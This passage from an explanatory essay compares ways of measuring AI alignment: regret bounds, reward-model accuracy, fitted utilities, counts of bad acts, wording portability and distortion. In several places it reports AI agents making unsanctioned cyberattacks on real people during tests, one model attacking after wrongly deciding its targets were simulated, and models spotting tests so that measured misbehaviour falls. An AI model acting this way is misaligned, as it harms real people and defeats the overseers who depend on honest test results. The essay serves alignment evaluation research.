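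For the near system with nine options to examine, m is 288.7 and r is 1, so the bound is 8.1 + 199.0 = 207.1. The largest possible regret is 99, so this bound rules nothing out. For a system that examines everything, the bound becomes useful when alignment exceeds 0.914, which means a correlation above 0.985. This threshold is much less strict than the 0.99985 required by EPIC's bound, but stricter than the 0.970 from the angle between reward functions.

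With several agents, the bound on the principals' average regret has separate terms for misalignment, individual mistakes, failures to cooperate and mismatched scales. The term for individual mistakes can be large even when the mistakes are small. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which perfectly rational agents all get their best possible result, but agents that are only slightly less capable can settle on nearly the worst. A separate bound uses collective alignment to limit how far the best achievable total falls below the total if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once. For the cars, those totals are 8 and 12.

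They tested the measures on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes. They held three of the measures at 0.9, varied the fourth from 0 to 1, and averaged the principals' results over 25 games at each step. The results improved as each measure rose, and alignment had more effect than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Games with up to about 1,000 outcomes showed much the same pattern, though the bounds became looser. But an average over random games can hide cases like the near system, where more ability makes the result far worse.

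They also tried to estimate the measures from limited samples, using 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. To judge an agent's capability, a tester has to know what better and worse results the agent could have achieved, and an agent whose ability never changes may never produce them. Estimating alignment was easy partly because each sample included the agent's own utilities. Nobody can observe those directly in a real system, so alignment may be harder to estimate than capability in practice.

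### Why consistent errors don't prove wrong goals

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors by how consistent they are. They gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and used the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. One interpretation is that failures dominated by bias reflect consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, while failures dominated by variance are closer to industrial accidents.

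On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, variance's share fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. In small models trained to imitate an optimiser step by step, bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

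RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. The smallest imitators consistently missed their target only because they couldn't follow the path to it. One of the researchers replied that the distinction was unclear, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way.

The objection holds in the 100-option example. If error is the squared shortfall from 100, bias accounts for 52% of the well-meaning system's error when it can examine nine options, even though its goals are perfect. For the near system, variance accounts for 71%, because it usually chooses well and occasionally finds option 1. Once it examines every option, its error is all bias. Its goals don't change, so the difference comes entirely from its search.

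Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a first gap, between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and a second, between that objective and the intended one. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink as ability grows, so that the second dominates where designers have specified the objective badly. That fits the near system. But they think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, so their experiments couldn't measure it.

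### Present results and future systems

Someone who cares about results and is choosing between two systems doesn't need to know whether a loss comes from wrong goals or poor ability, as long as neither system will change and the decisions stay the same. They should choose a near system that examines nine options over a well-meaning system that examines one, because the near system gets them 82.9 instead of 50.5.

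The boundary between goals and ability can also be hard to draw. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested whether 14 language models could work out what a user wanted from a vague request. On a shopping task with clear instructions, the models all scored between 81% and 88%. When the request was vague and there were 15 candidate products, they identified the right one between 8% and 54% of the time. Dai and colleagues call this skill task alignment, but if a model has the goal of helping and misunderstands the request, the problem is one of ability. GPT-5.4 models typically committed to a task within about two turns. The success rate alone doesn't show whether they were bad at recognizing that information was missing or had little inclination to ask for it.

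The case for measuring goals is much stronger when ability is about to change. A tester who watched the near system improve as it went from one option to nine might expect further improvement, but with the same goals and a full search, it gives the person 1. The far system's record over that range would mislead the tester just as much in the other direction.

An alignment score alone doesn't provide the forecast either, because the near system would score better than the far one. A tester needs to know the system's utility function, especially its values for the options it ranks highest, and to calculate what a more able system would choose with that function. On the full list, that calculation gives the goals-first losses of 99 and 0. It assumes that the successor keeps the same goals, which is more plausible if the successor is the same model with more time to search than if it is a newly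 trained model.

### What data would separate the two causes

One approach is to vary ability while keeping the goals fixed. In the 100-option example, a tester could let each system examine more and more options and compare it with the well-meaning system. When the near system examines k options, it falls behind by k − 1, which is 1 with two options but 24 with 25. A tester therefore has to try high levels of ability, where failures may also be more dangerous, so these trials should be run in a simulation.

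A tester can change how much computing a language model agent may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising this limit changes the agent's measured capability, although the model's weights stay the same. But more computing may also affect things other than ability. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent on longer reasoning runs, even among runs on the same question.

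Another approach is to change a model's goals while keeping the effect on its ability similar. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examines models that misbehave more after further training. Such training might simply make a model worse at recalling facts or resisting a misleading user, so the study flags any model whose capability score drops more than 5 percentage points below the original's. It also compares models trained under similar conditions on different content. The training meant to induce misbehaviour caused the larger change in behaviour, which a general loss of ability can't explain. But bigger drops in capability tended to go with bigger changes in behaviour, so poor ability may still explain part of the effect.

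Comparisons between existing models are less informative because the models differ in both goals and ability. In a simulation of AI agents doing business by email, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found a correlation of −0.07 between capability rank and the rate of misaligned messages (p = 0.83). This gives no sign of a link, but it doesn't show that making a particular model more capable would leave its behaviour unchanged.

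*No More, No Less* (2026) has a more useful design. It places a cue that helps with the user's task and an irrelevant instruction in the same material. In one example, three agents all used the cue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the instruction. Because the other two also used the cue, a failure to find or read the material can't explain why they followed the instruction. They may still have wrongly thought the user wanted them to follow it.

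Records of what a system examined and understood can help too. If a log shows that the near system looked at both option 1 and option 100 and picked option 1, limited search can't explain the choice. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives models an opportunity to respond improperly to a threat, and classifies each run by whether the model's reasoning shows that it understood the threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved with full awareness in 62.1% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 4.2%. GPT-5.4-mini behaved properly without showing awareness in 3.2% of runs. If we counted only bad behaviour, those runs would look like evidence of good goals, when the model may just have missed the threat.

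A real incident shows why such records matter. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July 2026 during which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, the technical report counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Only some of these targeted real people and organisations, and according to the report, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it didn't, the attacks might have come from a mistaken belief rather than indifference to harm. Testers could investigate by replaying the scenario in a simulation and telling the model that its target is a real person. If the model believed them and attacked just as often, a mistaken belief about the target would probably not be the main explanation.

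## What the choice means for testing reward models and language models

Anyone who tests a language model has less information than the 100-option example provides. They can't list every possible response, they have no exact utility function for the person, and they can't look up what the model values. The tests they use instead each measure either values or results, and recent experiments show how well some of these tests predict the results people get.

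### Accuracy as a utility gap

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements about which of two responses is better, then train the language model to get high scores from it. The usual fit assumes that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

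where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred.

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons it gets right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model tested averaged 84.1%.

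Accuracy compares two reward functions without training a policy, so it is a kind of utility gap. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, it gives every comparison the same weight, however much is at stake. If we drew four of the 100 options at random and had each system pick the best, the near system would be right 96% of the time and the far system 4%. The near system would beat every reward model on the benchmark, yet a policy fully optimized for its utilities would pick option 1.

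### How well accuracy predicts results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and regret directly. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each one. Each model took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a language model for the copy and for the true reward, and calculated

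share of gain = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)].

J is the expected true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and π and π* are the policies optimised for the copy and the true reward. One minus this share is regret divided by the improvement that was available over the starting policy. (π* is only the policy that training found, so it may not be the best one.)

They optimised using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores are used to train the language model. Accuracy predicted the share of gain fairly well for best-of-n and less well for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

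They also worked out what to expect if a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Accuracy then fixes the correlation ρ between the score and the true reward:

ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − ½)),

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. For best-of-n, ρ is also the share of gain. A reward model with 75% accuracy would therefore achieve 71% of the possible gain, however many responses it chose from. The actual results included cases far from the predicted relationship. With some choices of true reward, heavier optimisation kept improving the responses, and with others it eventually made them worse. Accuracy is enough to predict regret when errors are random noise, but not when they favour particular bad responses.

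In best-of-n, the reward model chooses from a small menu of the language model's ordinary responses. The utility gap predicted average regret well on small random menus in the 100-option example, so it makes sense that accuracy works better here. Reinforcement learning keeps shifting the policy towards whatever scores highest. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted the results of reinforcement learning when the test compared excellent responses with middling ones, while comparing middling responses with poor ones worked better for best-of-n.

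Malik and colleagues found the same difference. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 strongly predicted the results. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had a different base model from the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

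### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Reinforcement learning takes time, and a reward model also affects how quickly the language model improves. In the simplest case, training raises or lowers the weight on a response at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the current average reward).

If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the second factor is close to 0 and very little changes.

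Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training must be slow when rewards vary little across the responses a language model is likely to give. Reducing this variance to a thousandth raises their lower limit on training time tenfold. They tested this with five reward models trained on different data and a sixth made by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, which kept its accuracy at 100%. The true reward rose more slowly with the sixth model than with less accurate ones, some of which correctly ranked only about two thirds of pairs of the language model's own responses.

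A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still not share the true utility function. A correct ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another, and training depends on those differences. In the first few rounds, training with some inaccurate reward models gave better results than training with the true reward. The advantage was temporary, because with enough training the true reward levelled off sooner under such models and could start to fall.

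*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that certain reward model errors speed up training. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the language model initially gives them with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. The average reward is −0.62. The weight on the best response grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the weight on the mediocre one at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The language model soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, and can then take arbitrarily long to find the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, training moves directly toward the best response.

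That error widens the utility gap but helps the person. Both reward functions have the same best policy, so regret would be 0 with either one if training ran to the end. When training time is limited, the language model reaches more of the available improvement with the error than without it.

Other errors do no harm because the language model rarely gives the responses they affect. The near system's mistake about option 1 is harmless for this reason if the starting policy almost never picks that option and training is short, but a longer run or a more thorough search could still find the option.

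Shang and colleagues used this theory to adjust accuracy. The adjusted measure ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the bad responses below the language model's current average, since training won't move the language model towards them. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but neither was reliable.

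Two specialised studies also found weak links. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts.

| Source | How the reward model was used | Correlation between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
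| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-n | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, one round | 0.20 on the model's own responses, −0.54 on others |

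These figures aren't strictly comparable. Those from Malik and colleagues and *R-Align* are ordinary correlations, while the rest are rank correlations, and any correlation also depends on which reward models a study includes. Malik and colleagues covered a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In *R-Align*, every reward model's accuracy was between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to predict results with. In the same study, a score that also checked the reasons behind each verdict had a correlation of 0.947 with results. Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that works badly for training, and they warn that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement.

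Three of these studies (by Wen, Razin, Shang and their respective colleagues) used another reward model in place of human preferences. This made regret measurable, but any fault that reward model shared with the models being tested would have gone unnoticed.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model's answers

A reward model outputs explicit scores, but a tester has to infer a language model's values before comparing them with a person's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The study used 500 outcomes. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked each question in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first answer.

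They assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ is 1 for x and 0 for y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. The researchers chose the means and variances that best fitted the answers, then checked how well they predicted answers to other questions.

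Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, with the model preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the possible outcomes. This check matters because this method infers the distances between utilities from how consistently a model answers, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern approach derives them from gambles.

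Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny having this preference if asked directly.

Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference where it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also lets models answer that both actions are equally good or that it depends, and reports separately how often they do. This partly addresses Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point that some options may not be comparable, but it leaves gaps in the utility function that a distance measure would have to fill.

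### Do models act on the values they state?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. This distinction matters a great deal for the first view, because the point of measuring a system's utilities was to predict its choices in new situations.

Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' fitted utilities and their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. But naming a painting is only an answer, and nothing happens as a result.

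In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities for seven models. These utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the work done for a high-ranked outcome with the work done for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which.

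| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out both the explanation that the models were already doing their best and the explanation that the judges couldn't recognise better work. The last shows that a consequence can affect quality, at least when developers have probably trained models to avoid it.

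Zhou and Ackerman cite other work, by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted with a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. A fitted utility function may therefore predict some kinds of behaviour and not others, so a tester would have to check the kind that matters.

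The most serious evidence that models' actions can conflict with their answers comes from AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity tests, in which models acted against real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations with Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind the most severe case. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

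During the task, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, on grounds the researchers judged invalid. Models from other developers gave similar results.

A model can say that an act would be harmful without preferring to avoid it, so the experiment doesn't directly test a fitted utility function. But a tester who relied on the model's answers would have mispredicted the decision that mattered.

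### Counting bad acts

The alternative is to watch what models do. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, commonly include the share of simulated tasks in which a model did something it shouldn't, such as deceiving a user or exceeding its permissions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test. AISI used language models to simulate every part of a cybersecurity exercise, so no action could affect the outside world, and turned off the filters that would normally block attacks. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

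Such a count belongs to the second view because it measures what a system does, but it differs from regret. Suppose a tester offers the near and far systems every possible pair from the 100 options and counts how often each picks option 1, the person's worst. The near system does so in 99 of the 4,950 pairs and the far system in 98, so the count makes them look almost equally bad. But the person's average regret is 1.0 with the near system and 32.7 with the far system, because the far system also makes the worse choice in nearly all the other pairs.

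A count of bad acts doesn't measure how much harm each act does, unless testers grade the acts by severity. It also doesn't measure what a better system would have achieved. For example, a model that refuses every request commits no bad acts, but it also gives its users none of the help it could have. Since testers design scenarios to provoke misconduct, the rate of misconduct in a test may be very different from the rate in ordinary use.

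For some purposes, a count is still the right thing to report. If no benefit could justify an act, estimating the regret precisely adds little, and a rise in the count from one model to the next is a warning even without that estimate.

### The same decision in different words

A system can also do well on one version of a problem and badly on another that differs only in wording. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) splits each prompt into two parts. Part x contains everything that affects the evaluator's utility, such as the amounts of money in a game, and part z contains the rest, such as whether a player is called "Participant 365" or "Employee 47".

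A model counts as aligned on a prompt if its probabilities for the available actions give the evaluator the highest possible expected utility, so that its regret is 0. If only one set of probabilities achieves this for each x, an aligned model must behave identically on all prompts with the same x. A model whose behaviour changes with the wording while x stays the same must then have positive regret on at least one of those prompts. If several actions are equally good, a model can switch between them with no regret, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove positive regret.

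Dong and colleagues used seven games from experimental economics, each in 40 different wordings. They used some of the wordings to fit a simple formula that predicts a model's action from the payoffs, then tested it on a wording they had left out. For comparison, they fitted another formula to the left-out wording itself. They measured the gap between the two sets of results by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

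The average distance was 0.349 for the four main models. It was 0.052 for choices between lotteries and 0.525 for games about sharing money or trusting a partner. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the average from 0.373 to 0.326, but increased the distance in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide money and the other can reject the proposal.

These distances probably exaggerate the problem. Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins before comparing them, so a small change in the formula can push many predictions into a neighbouring bin. Moving to a new wording increased the size of the prediction errors by only about 1% with reasoning and 3% without.

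Portability also can't show that a model is aligned. The near system makes the same choices however someone words the options, so it would pass a portability test perfectly while picking option 1. A failure doesn't indicate how much the evaluator loses either, because the distance doesn't measure the stakes.

### When a model suspects a test

A test is supposed to stand in for real use, but a model may be able to tell the two apart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises no tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 10%. If a later version has the same tendencies but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 2%, even though users are no safer. Tests that the model recognises cannot reveal this form of goal misgeneralisation.

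Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in replays of the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The attack rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

Bad behaviour in a test raises the opposite problem, since a model that thinks its victims are simulated might spare real ones. In Dong and colleagues' terms, whether a scenario is real seems to be part of x, because attacking simulated victims harms nobody. A model could then behave differently in tests and in real use without any regret, provided it always knew which it was in. The July incident shows why nobody should rely on a model always knowing this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important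 evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Distortion when users disagree

The tests described so far mostly compare a model with one person or one standard, but the same language model may serve millions of people who want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a training method can serve them on average. For a given population of users,

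ratio = highest achievable average utility / average utility under the trained policy.

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy for the average user.

Developers learn which response each user prefers, but a single comparison doesn't show how strongly. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.2 and response B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B is better on average, with a mean value of 0.4 compared with 0.12 for A. Each user chooses with Boltzmann rationality, where a larger β means more consistent choices.

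If β is 1, A wins only 44% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them correctly prefers B. If β is 10, A wins 53%, and a language model trained on this data with no penalty for changing will always give response A. The ratio is then 0.4/0.12 = 3.3. More consistent users make the result worse because their choices carry less information about how much they care.

Gölz and colleagues prove that for large β, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves a distortion of about β/2. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. In practice, RLHF also penalises a language model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model it started as. With that penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs of responses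 people compare.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the reference policy and the source of the responses people compare. The paper studies a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. If neither the reference policy nor the source is more than e^B times as likely as the other to produce any given response, distortion in a typical case grows as β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two match exactly, distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate apart from a constant factor. A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses.

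Unlike regret, a ratio of utilities depends on where we put the zero. If we add 1 to every utility in the example, no user's preferences change, but the ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.4/1.12 = 1.25, while the average regret stays at 0.28. To use distortion, we therefore need a reason to treat some outcome, such as having no assistant, as worth exactly 0. Distortion and average regret both also require a common scale for all users, and changing that scale would change β too.

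Distortion is a worst case over possible populations, so it describes a training method and can't show how well a particular language model serves its actual users.

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy | Comparisons with known answers | Frequent ranking errors | Stakes, rare errors at the top, slow training |
| Regret after training | A true reward or a stand-in, and a trained policy | What the person loses in the tasks tested | Losses in other tasks, and the cause |
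| Utilities fitted to answers | Many forced choices, and the person's utilities | Differences in stated values | Whether the model acts on them |
| Count of bad acts | Scenarios and a definition of a bad act | Misconduct of the kinds defined | Stakes, lost benefits, behaviour the model hides in tests |
| Behaviour portability | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant details | Choices that depend on wording | Consistently bad choices |
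| Distortion | A model of users' choices, a common scale and a zero point | How badly a method can serve the average user | How a particular model serves actual users |
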